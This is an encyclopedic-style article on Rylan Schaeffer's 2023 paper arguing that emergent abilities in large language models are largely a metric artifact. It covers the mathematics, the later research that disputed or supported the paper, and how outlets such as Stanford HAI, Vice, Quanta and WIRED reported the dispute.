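# Rylan Schaeffer in Press Coverage of Emergent Abilities in Language Models

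## Emergent abilities, the Stanford paper and the press coverage

Rylan Schaeffer is a machine-learning researcher who drew press attention in the spring of 2023, while he was a graduate student at Stanford University, for a paper about large language models. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Their developers had noticed that a bigger model could sometimes do things that smaller models of the same design could not do at all, such as adding three-digit numbers, and that these skills seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers called them emergent abilities. Schaeffer and two co-authors argued that the skills seem to appear suddenly mostly because of how researchers score the models. They called the sudden appearance a mirage, and headline writers used the word too.

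The dispute is about whether new abilities appear suddenly and whether anyone can predict them, which the coverage often treated as the same question. They are separate because an ability could appear suddenly at a predicted model size, or develop gradually in a way that no one had predicted.

### What counts as emergent

The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper by sixteen researchers, most of them at Google and three at Stanford. Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it but it is "present in larger models". They conclude that extending the trend line from small models would not have predicted the ability. They trace the concept to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" is the standard reference for the idea that enough change in quantity can bring a change in kind.

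"Smaller" and "larger" refer to scale, meaning how big a model is and how much effort went into training it. Researchers measure scale by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text, or the computing power used, expressed as the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. These usually rise together, so it makes little difference which one goes on the horizontal axis of a graph. One exception is Chinchilla, a model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, which has a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but took about as much computing to train. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the models that Wei and colleagues compared rose clearly above guessing at between 3 and 5 × 10²³ operations, a fairly narrow band, while their parameter counts ranged from 70 billion to 280 billion. The threshold for an ability is also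 not fixed, since better training data, for instance, could lower it.

Whether an ability is "present" depends on a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Exact match gives full credit for a completely correct answer and none for anything else. If a model is asked for 415 + 268, the answer 684 earns zero under exact match, the same as 12 or a blank line. A partial-credit metric would give 684 some credit for its two correct digits. In the 2022 paper, an ability is absent while the score stays near what random guessing would earn, and present once the score is well above that. The definition therefore depends on the choice of metric, though its wording does not include one.

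The definition, read strictly, does not require a sudden change either. A score that rose gradually from chance over a long run of model sizes would satisfy it. The suddenness comes from how Wei and colleagues describe their graphs, in which performance stays near random up to a critical scale and then climbs. They compare this to a phase transition in physics (freezing water is a familiar example). Nobody in the later argument denies that large models can do things small ones can't. The dispute is over the shape of the curve in between, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

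### BIG-bench and the evidence for jumps

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), a 2022 collection of 204 tasks for testing language models. It was the work of 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). On most of the tasks, performance improved steadily as models got bigger. On others, scores stayed near zero across a range of sizes and then jumped, which the BIG-bench researchers called "breakthrough" behavior. In one arithmetic set (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Scores jumped at about the same scale when models had to unscramble words, transliterate the phonetic alphabet or answer questions in Persian.

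Perhaps the most persuasive case in the 2022 paper is Word in Context, a test from outside BIG-bench of whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a given sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training might be to blame. Google then scaled up PaLM, a model of the same general design, to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. Scale alone had fixed a failure that experts had reasonably attributed to something else, which is a good argument against confident prediction. It is a weaker argument for suddenness, because the next-largest PaLM model had only 62 billion parameters, and with no models in between, the graph doesn't show whether performance jumped or rose steadily.

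Wei and colleagues also applied the term to techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped those with about 100 billion, although another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different type. By contrast, a "scratchpad" for intermediate results began to help with eight-digit addition at just 40 million parameters. "Emergent" in this literature therefore describes a pattern in a graph that can occur at almost any model size.

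They also anticipated the objection, writing that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that a finer measure, based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were flat. But they thought the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They added that the finer measure did not let them predict where a jump would occur.

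### The claim of April 2023

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made that caveat the main explanation. They argued that whether an ability looks emergent in a fixed set of answers from a family of models depends on the metric, because all-or-nothing scoring produces leaps while scoring that gives partial credit produces smooth, predictable improvement. As a secondary cause, they named test sets too small to pick up the rare successes of small models. They disputed both properties that they said defined emergence, sharpness and unpredictability, using a simple mathematical model, tests on GPT-3, a re-analysis of BIG-bench results and an experiment that produced artificial "emergence" in image-processing networks. Their conclusion, that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models", was more careful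 than the word "mirage" suggests.

The paper appeared as a preprint on 28 April 2023. In December it was one of two main-track papers to win an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Reporters in the first round of press coverage, in May and June, were therefore writing about a new preprint without the award that later reporters could cite.

### Schaeffer and the origin of the idea

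*Rylan Schaeffer*, a short biography on the conference-talk site Underline, dates from just before Schaeffer started at Stanford. It lists a master's degree from Harvard, a job as a data scientist at Uber, research at MIT and an internship at DeepMind. Much of his early work was in neuroscience. He later interned at Meta, on the team that builds its Llama language models. *Publications*, the list of papers on his website, includes the 2025 technical report on Google's Gemini 2.5.

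Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, his supervisor Sanmi Koyejo's group, lists Schaeffer as a fourth-year doctoral student. The entry is undated, but he was in his second year in May 2023, so it would fit the 2024–25 academic year and may well be out of date. He was still publishing with Koyejo in January 2026.

The fullest account of how the idea arose is in *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Schaeffer told the institute's writer that he began to have doubts at a lecture on emergent abilities. He noticed that many of the examples seemed to appear when researchers used "certain very specific ways of evaluating those models". Koyejo, the paper's senior author, gave Quanta Magazine a matching account nine months later, crediting the idea to Schaeffer, who had noticed that a model's performance seems to change with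 how one measures it. The lecturer is not named in either account. Brando Miranda, the paper's second author, was also a Stanford graduate student.

Others had suspected the metrics before Schaeffer. The 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities included a caveat about them, and the BIG-bench team had also raised the possibility, as Stanford HAI acknowledged. After the preprint came out, a research scientist at OpenAI posted that the company had made similar observations. Schaeffer's contribution was to derive predictions from the suspicion and test them. His other papers also contain a good deal of criticism, including a 2022 warning to neuroscientists about reading too much into deep-learning models of the brain, a satire in which a model gets perfect benchmark scores by training on the test questions, and a 2025 proposal that machine-learning conferences open a separate track for critiques.

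### Who covered it, and in whose words

Schaeffer and colleagues had meant to keep the paper "under wraps for a couple weeks", according to their announcement, but news of it had already spread. Stanford HAI published its article on 8 May, ten days after the preprint. The article is a university's account of its own researchers' work and shouldn't count as independent reporting. It quotes only Schaeffer, and its headline presents as fact what the paper's title phrases as a question.

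Vice covered the paper the same month. In June The New York Times mentioned it in a longer article about Silicon Valley's belief in a coming "singularity", the point at which machines move beyond human control. The AI news site The Decoder also covered it, as did Forbes, whose headline attributed the mirage claim to an "AI researcher". More coverage followed the award. Quanta, a science magazine, published an article in February 2024, which WIRED republished in March. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large professional society for computer scientists, covered the subject later that year. In September 2024 the AI company Imbue released a podcast interview, with written highlights, under the title *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*.

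The table sets out four of these pieces, chosen because they show how far Schaeffer's own voice varies from one to the next.

| Date | Outlet | How Schaeffer's voice appears | Defender of emergence quoted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2023 | Stanford HAI (university news page) | Quoted alone | No |
| 13 February 2024 | Quanta Magazine | Named and credited with the idea, not quoted | Yes |
| March 2024 | WIRED (republished from Quanta) | Named and credited with the idea, not quoted | Yes |
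| 19 September 2024 | Imbue (podcast) | Long interview | No, he is the only guest |

None of these four articles, at least, quotes both Schaeffer and his critics. In those that quote the critics, Koyejo presents the Stanford case, so someone who knows the dispute only from Quanta or WIRED has not read any quotes from Schaeffer.

He also sounded less certain when he had more room to explain himself. He told the Stanford writer that once you change the metrics, "the mirage disappears". In the podcast sixteen months later, he said of the same question that "the jury is definitely still out", and that maybe you can get emergent abilities after all. His published remarks don't show whether he had changed his mind as other researchers' follow-up work came in or simply had more time to qualify his answer.

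No press article from 2025 or 2026 appears to quote Schaeffer on emergence or scaling. His later views are in his research papers, including a 2024 study of why the largest models' abilities have remained hard to predict and a 2026 paper that proposes three scaling laws for forecasting models' scores when they must write out an answer.

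## Do abilities appear suddenly? Schaeffer's explanation to reporters

Schaeffer and his co-authors used examples from addition, baseball and basketball to explain to reporters how harsh scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. The examples are easier to follow than the paper's mathematics, but they leave out conditions the argument needs, so it helps to see the mathematics first.

### How gradual improvement can look like a jump

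A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit). Its loss measures its error and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Many researchers have found that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly along a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore model the loss per token of a network with N parameters as (N/c)ᵅ, where c is a constant and α is a negative number. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so the chance p of getting a token right is exp(−loss), which rises smoothly toward 1 as N grows.

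Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long. Under exact match, the model scores only if every token is right, which has probability pᴸ if errors are independent. A metric that counts wrong tokens gives L(1 − p) on average, which falls in a straight line as p rises. The two metrics compare as follows for a five-token answer.

| Chance p of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
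|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token from the average answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. Under exact match, the first increase adds 14 percentage points to the score and the second adds 42. The effect is larger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, the score is less than 0.1% when p is 0.7, about 12% when p is 0.9, and 82% when p is 0.99.

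Small tests make the bottom of the curve look even flatter. A model with a true score of 3% gets zero on a 20-question test about half the time. When p is 0.3, the true score is 0.24%, and the model would need about 400 questions to average one correct answer. A score of zero makes either model seem unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often have too few large models, so neighboring points on a graph can fall on either side of the steep part with nothing in between.

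They say in a footnote that the independence assumption is not true, and in their appendix they call one step "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". For example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors occur together, more answers are completely correct than pᴸ predicts, so exact match would rise less steeply than in the table. The assumption makes the effect look stronger than it is, though only perfectly correlated errors would remove it.

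Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice and there is nothing to multiply. The usual metric gives full credit if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. With two options, a model that raises its probability on the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, only moves from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better). This matters because Wei and colleagues had cited jumps on classification tasks as a reason to think metrics were not the whole explanation.

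However, a benchmark averages many questions, and if models start answering them correctly at different sizes, the average still rises gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a benchmark score as the probability that a model's underlying score exceeds a threshold. That probability can change sharply while the underlying scores change smoothly, but only if many of them are close to the threshold at the same time.

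### The paper's three tests

For the first test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After giving each model two examples, they asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer, performance improved steadily instead. They then returned to exact match with more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance, with scores falling as answers got longer, roughly as pᴸ predicts.

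The answers were identical in both cases, so only the metric can explain the different shapes. This is strong evidence about the published graphs for these two tasks, but weaker evidence that arithmetic skill grows smoothly, because there are only four points and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. Partial credit can also reward a model that can't multiply, since it could learn to get the last digit of a product right using only the last digits of the two numbers.

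The second test used published BIG-bench results, because most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities were private. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps using the BIG-bench team's own score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighboring model sizes. A curve with one big leap and many tiny steps therefore scores high. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list that Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, had annotated by hand, 4 metrics showed emergence. Exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities on that list.

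Wei and colleagues had found no clear trend in the kinds of tasks that showed emergence. If the metrics were responsible, one would expect a strong pattern by metric and none by subject. But the 92% figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of all BIG-bench tasks scored with those two metrics. If most tasks were, the two metrics would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply, in effect, that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways and that the jumps don't appear under the other metrics.

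They also warn that anyone who looks at enough graphs will find some jumps by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at around a million. The product is about 88,000, which is still large enough for their warning to hold.

The paper then examines LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On four tasks, LaMDA's performance had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, but the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) dispute this result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and their objection is a good one. Take a four-option test on which each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A 100% has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the questions.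 A model can therefore improve its Brier score a great deal just by becoming less confident, and only scores below 0.75 show any knowledge.

Du and colleagues applied this to the LaMDA graphs. They suspect that the Stanford team divided each score by the number of options, since the values would otherwise be too low. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beats random guessing on the four tasks. The smooth curve would then mostly reflect models learning to hedge, and every model but the largest would lack the ability.

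For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce sudden jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, that share jumped. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every image in a short sequence was classified correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create the appearance of emergence, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language task.

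All-or-nothing scoring of single questions is not enough to produce a jump, which counts against the multiple-choice part of the argument. Ordinary accuracy in image classification marks each image right or wrong, much like the multiple-choice grade, although Stanford HAI told readers that vision researchers don't use the harsh metrics common in language research. In the paper's own experiment with handwritten digits, this accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the network, and the jump appeared only when several images had to be right together.

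### Harsh judges, baseball and basketball

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the metrics that show emergence "are very harsh judges." The article adds that such metrics judge smaller models more harshly. That fairly describes the effect, although the rule is the same for every model. In the five-token example, a model that gets half its tokens right scores 3%, while one that gets 99% of them right scores 95%.

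The article reports that the team looked at 29 metrics and that 25 showed no emergence. The preprint's 22 May 2023 revision and the conference version both count 39 metrics, which leaves at least 34 without emergence. Stanford HAI published the article two weeks before the revision, so its figures may come from the first version, but they may also be a mistake. Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* printed the same figures more than a year later, months after the conference version came out.

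In both articles, Schaeffer describes the remaining four as "all sharp, deforming, non-continuous metrics". The paper more carefully describes "many" of its five metrics as nonlinear or discontinuous.

Both articles also describe progress under the gentler metrics as "continuous, linear growth", but the paper claims only that improvement is smooth and predictable. Token edit distance is roughly linear in the error rate per token, but the error rate is not linear in model size. According to slides for a Stanford reading group that discussed the paper in March 2026, edit distance doesn't follow a straight line even when plotted against the logarithm of model size, though it is often smoother than exact match.

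Stanford HAI's example is an addition problem with an answer that is "off by one digit", which exact match scores no better than one that is off by a billion digits. Token edit distance doesn't reward closeness in value, although most readers will take the example to mean that a metric should. If each digit is one token, 978 and 376 score the same as answers to 100 + 278, because each has one wrong digit, although the first is off by 600 and the second by 2. Schaeffer's wording in Communications of the ACM is better, because he speaks of one digit or a billion digits being wrong.

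Neither kind of partial credit necessarily measures what people want from a model. The paper concedes that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that human judgment might itself have thresholds. According to the reading-group slides, many of the abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of the chance of getting each token right, in which case a smooth curve for tokens is a poor guide to them.

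The baseball example comes from a joint email from all three authors to Vice, which quotes it at length in *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers* (2023). If you rate baseball players by the average distance they hit the ball, the scores will probably be spread smoothly. If you ask only whether a player's average exceeds 325 feet, many players will score 0 and only the best will score 1. The authors call both metrics valid and say only that nobody should be surprised when the second gives a discontinuous result.

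This illustrates a threshold well, and so also the multiple-choice grade. It leaves out growth, because it compares different players at one time. An emergent ability would be more like a single player whose average goes from 322 feet to 327. The example also doesn't show how exact match works on a long answer, where the score rises steeply because the model has to get many things right at once. Vice, however, used arithmetic as its main example of what the paper had debunked. It described the task as adding five-digit numbers, but the paper tested four-digit ones (the answers can have five digits).

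In the same email, the authors wrote that "there's no giant leap of capability", which is a stronger statement than the paper makes. The paper's limitations section says it should not be read as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

Schaeffer gave Communications of the ACM a similar example from basketball. A hundred players each take 100 three-point shots, and only one makes 90. If the others all fall just short, the success rate at the 90% cutoff is 1%, even though the average player makes about 88% of the shots. The magazine then extends the example in its own words, adding another 100 players, three of whom reach the cutoff by making one more shot each. It reports that the average for all 200 players goes up by "a percent", while the success rate improves by 300%.

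The first figure is wrong, because three extra baskets in 20,000 shots raise the average by 0.015 percentage points. The second is right if one compares the same 200 players before and after, since the number who reach the cutoff rises from one to four. The correction makes the example more striking, because the average barely moves.

The example works because nearly everyone starts just below the cutoff. If the players' scores ranged evenly from 20% to 95%, one more basket each would move very few of them past the cutoff. The same condition applies to multiple-choice tests, but it is missing from both sports examples. A closer analogy for exact match would be counting how often a player makes five shots in a row. Someone who makes half of all shots would do it 3% of the time, and someone who makes 90% would do it 59% of the time.

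### Jumps that remain under finer metrics

If Schaeffer is right, a jump should disappear when researchers switch to a continuous metric, and it often does. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that metric choice explains only some of the reported cases, because other researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures too.

Some of that evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tasks, performance improved smoothly from the start as loss fell. The other four tasks were two collections of exam questions and a set of math word problems given in both English and Chinese. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then rose. Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions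 with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The turning point came at the same loss when they counted a Brier score of 0.75 as guessing.

This is a problem for the first step of the derivation. The smoothly falling loss is an average over all the text a model trains on, and it can keep falling while the model makes no progress on exam questions. So the chance p for a particular task doesn't have to follow the average. However, Du and colleagues describe a long flat stretch followed by a gradual rise, which fits the 2022 definition of emergence but isn't very sudden.

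Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a more abrupt change in Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten times each, changing only the random starting point. In one task, the model is given a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and has to predict the next number. The answer is one token and the measure is the probability the model gives it, so neither compounding nor a cutoff can produce a jump. The probability stayed very low for much of training, then shot up between two consecutive saved versions of the model.

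They also traced the jump to parts of the model that learned, at that moment, to look back at the relevant earlier numbers. Copying those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the missing performance.

These jumps happen during the training of a single model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues were writing about differences between models of different sizes, a distinction they draw in their appendix. Chance connects the two, because it affected when each run learned the task and whether it did at all. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add also split into distinct groups, even when they differ only in their random starting point. The groups remain under a continuous version of exact match that uses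 the loss on the worst token.

An ability can therefore appear abruptly in each model while the share of models that have it rises gradually with size. A graph with one trained model at each size could show a jump whether that share rises gradually or suddenly, and a continuous metric would not remove it. To tell which is happening, researchers have to train several models at every size, which is cheap for models as small as Pythia but very expensive for the large models in dispute.

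## How Quanta Magazine presented the dispute

Stephen Ornes covered the dispute for Quanta Magazine on 13 February 2024, before most of that evidence existed. His article gave general readers both the Stanford argument and the objections to it. Quanta had presented the subject very differently eleven months earlier.

### What Quanta's readers had heard in 2023

Ornes also wrote Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models*, published on 16 March 2023, six weeks before the Stanford preprint. It opens with a BIG-bench task in which models had to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models produced nonsense, medium-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. Ethan Dyer, a Google researcher who helped organize BIG-bench, told Ornes that such results surprised him even though he tried to expect surprises.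 The headline and subheading both call the abilities unpredictable, and Ornes writes in his own voice that emergence leads to unpredictability.

He wrote that about 5% of BIG-bench tasks showed sudden "breakthroughs", which helped readers see how uncommon they were. But he also wrote of "hundreds" of emergent abilities, when the list Jason Wei had compiled a few months earlier had 137.

Nobody in the article suggests that scoring might cause the jumps, although both the BIG-bench team and Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2022. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, offers two explanations that both assume the jumps are real: larger models might learn something fundamentally new, or they might pick up statistical shortcuts that smaller ones can't.

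Further down in the article, however, Quanta reported that accuracy rose more gradually when Dyer's team turned the emoji task into a multiple-choice test. This supports the general idea that the shape of the curve depends on how researchers test the model. It fits less well with the Stanford paper's specific criticism of multiple-choice scoring, since multiple choice made the curve smoother here.

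### The article of February 2024

Ornes begins with the jumps in performance on BIG-bench and the 2022 paper that called such abilities emergent, then turns to the Stanford reply. Koyejo speaks for the authors and credits the idea to Schaeffer, who is not quoted. Koyejo's wording is milder than the paper's. He told Ornes that strong claims of emergence have "as much to do with the way we choose ..." as with the models themselves. In their abstract, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute emergent abilities to the choice of metric "rather than" to fundamental changes in the models.

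The article's main example is three-digit addition, which GPT-3 and LaMDA seemed to learn all at once in BIG-bench. Ornes points out that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34, yet both count as wrong under exact match. He then writes that the Stanford team tested the same task with a metric that gives partial credit. This is slightly wrong, because the team used four-digit addition problems and gave them only to GPT-3. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research center at Georgetown University, makes the same mistake. The mistake doesn't affect the point about metrics, but readers could think the Stanford team had rescored the same results that were used to argue for emergence.

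Four outside researchers then object. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University says the paper doesn't explain which metrics will show a jump or when, and Xia Hu of Rice University expects larger future models to be harder to explain away. Ornes paraphrases Wei, by then at OpenAI, and quotes Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic at greater length. The article ends with Tamkin's call for a "science of prediction" so that the next generation of models does not take people by surprise. By this point Ornes has moved, without saying so, from whether abilities appear suddenly to whether anyone can forecast them.

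### Wei: only the right answer counts

Ornes gives Wei's objection one sentence: the earlier reports were sound because in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. The full argument is in a 2023 blog post by Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, and goes roughly like this:

1. A metric should measure what people want from a model.
2. In arithmetic, people want the right answer. A near miss is no use to them, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.
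3. Exact match is therefore the metric that counts for arithmetic.
4. Under exact match, scores stay flat and then jump.

Wei concludes that the jumps are significant even if another metric improves smoothly. He adds that researchers work to raise benchmark scores, so a benchmark that rewarded near misses would encourage the wrong thing.

Wei's example is almost the same as Quanta's. Asked for 15 + 23, a model that answers 37 is closer than one that answers −2.591, but he sees no point in rewarding it. He is right that partial credit involves arbitrary choices, such as whether to count wrong digits or distance in value. The claim that near misses are useless is convincing for sums but less so for tasks such as translation, where a version with one wrong word can still be helpful.

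Even if every step of Wei's argument is right, it doesn't rebut the Stanford claim, because he is arguing that the curve's shape matters and Schaeffer and colleagues were explaining why it has that shape. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, uses an analogy to show how both can be right. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, but the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply around the time the jumps reach one meter. Similarly, suppose a bookkeeper will only use a model that gets at least 90% of five-digit answers right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 95% of the time scores 77% and one that manages 98% scores 90%, so an improvement of three percentage points per digit makes the model useful to the bookkeeper.

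The same post gives a better reason for taking all-or-nothing scores seriously. One mistake can throw a long chain of reasoning completely off track, so the task itself, not a researcher's choice of metric, requires every step to be right. The Stanford paper recommends continuous metrics for forecasting but leaves room for all-or-nothing metrics, telling researchers who prefer them to use enough test questions to measure low scores accurately.

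Quanta's paraphrase left out Wei's stronger points. He writes that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact-match scores, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that the curve might look smooth if researchers trained enough models of in-between sizes. Even then, they could not predict the rise from the flat part of the curve, which is enough for him to call the ability emergent. Wei and the Stanford team therefore disagree more about prediction and less about suddenness than Quanta's readers would have thought.

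### Tamkin: some jumps remain under continuous metrics

Tamkin praised the way the paper breaks multistep tasks into their parts, but told Ornes, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He argued that scoring can't explain every jump because the literature contains some that remain on one-step tasks or under continuous metrics.

The logic is sound, and one solid example would be enough. It also doesn't contradict the published paper, in which Schaeffer and colleagues allow that some abilities "might genuinely be abruptly appearing". *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that jumps will become gradual under continuous scores. It states that a break in the continuous score itself, once researchers have removed any cutoffs and rounding, would count against this prediction.

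Wei's blog post gives two possible examples of sharp changes that don't depend on exact-match scoring. On the BIG-bench task of transliterating the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink as models grow. Some BIG-bench scores that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. The kink is the better evidence, because a partial-credit metric can be sharp too. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, two common measures of overlap with a reference text, change steeply when the error rate per token changes only slightly. BLEU can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because it looks for matching runs of four words.

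However, a 2023 study by Mengzhou Xia and others found that models' perplexity on the correct options, which is lower when a model assigns them higher probability, falls smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that this is the wrong measure for a multiple-choice test, because a model can assign higher probability to all the options, including the wrong ones, without getting better at telling them apart. Xia's team had seen the perplexity of right and wrong options fall together until late in training.

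In March 2024, a month after Ornes's article, Du and colleagues reported that some abilities stay at the level of guessing until loss falls below a threshold. This finding also explains how a threshold in model size could arise. With a fixed amount of training text, they write the loss of a model with N parameters as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)ᵅ, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability needs a loss below η, the model must have at least about N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. More training text also lowers the loss, so a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same threshold. The finding supports Tamkin only in part, because scores rise gradually once the loss falls below the threshold.

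*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models trained on artificial number sequences. Models of every size learned to resume a previously seen sequence once their loss reached about 0.065. They began learning to continue the sequence after its first step earlier, at a loss slightly above 0.1. The match across sizes is good evidence for loss thresholds, at least in simple settings.

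More recent work looks for abrupt changes while a single model trains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responds to the Stanford critique by using continuous statistics instead of test scores. Several of these statistics, including measures of word length and vocabulary, change abruptly within the same short period of training, although the ordinary loss curve shows nothing unusual, so a scoring artifact is unlikely. But the statistics describe how the model's language changes and don't show that it gained a particular skill.

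The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia's one-token answers come closer to what Tamkin described. Each jump took at most 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The researchers also trained small models on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. The loss itself stayed level for long periods, then dropped each time the model learned which inputs determined one more output. When the researchers steered the model's attention toward the right inputs, it learned the task almost at once. The plateaus therefore came from the difficulty of finding the right inputs, which changing the metric would not affect.

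These are small models, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports something similar in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of full-scale language models. The researchers reset part of the 500-million-parameter version to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the 80 models split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. They remained split under a continuous measure of loss. Scores so far below chance mean that the first group had mostly failed to learn how to answer in the required format, so the split is less impressive than a sudden gain in knowledge would be.

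In the same paper's experiments with addition, successful models first appeared abruptly, when networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. Most training runs at that size still failed, so a graph with one model per size would usually show the change only at a much larger size.

Tamkin was therefore right that not all jumps are a mirage. He also told Ornes that models still improve in jumps as their size increases, but the evidence for that is weaker. The clearest abrupt changes occur during the training of individual models, most of them far smaller than the ones in the original dispute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists which sudden changes in behavior reflect real changes inside a model as an open question.

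### How strongly each publication put the claim

Schaeffer and colleagues made the paper's claims more cautious between versions. In the preprint, they write that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they change this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They state in both versions that they are not ruling out emergent abilities, but in the preprint they call "previously claimed" ones a likely mirage, and in the conference version they limit this to "some" of them. The more cautious text was already available when Ornes's article came out.

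An early report in The Decoder, *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged*, kept the denial, quoting it near the end. It also suggests that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, might be a real case of emergence that the Stanford team had not tested. This was a good guess, since the abrupt jumps in Pythia included tasks of this kind. The article is less cautious in one subheading, which calls emergent abilities "probably a mirage".

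The headlines differ more than the articles do.

| Date | Publication | Headline | What the headline alone suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Preprint | Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage? | There is reason for doubt |
| May 2023 | Stanford HAI | AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage | Emergent abilities are not real |
| 2023 | The Decoder | AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged | Someone disputes an accepted idea |
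| February 2024 | Quanta | How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills? | Models do learn unexpected skills, at a speed still in question |
| March 2024 | WIRED | Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage | Emergent abilities are not real |

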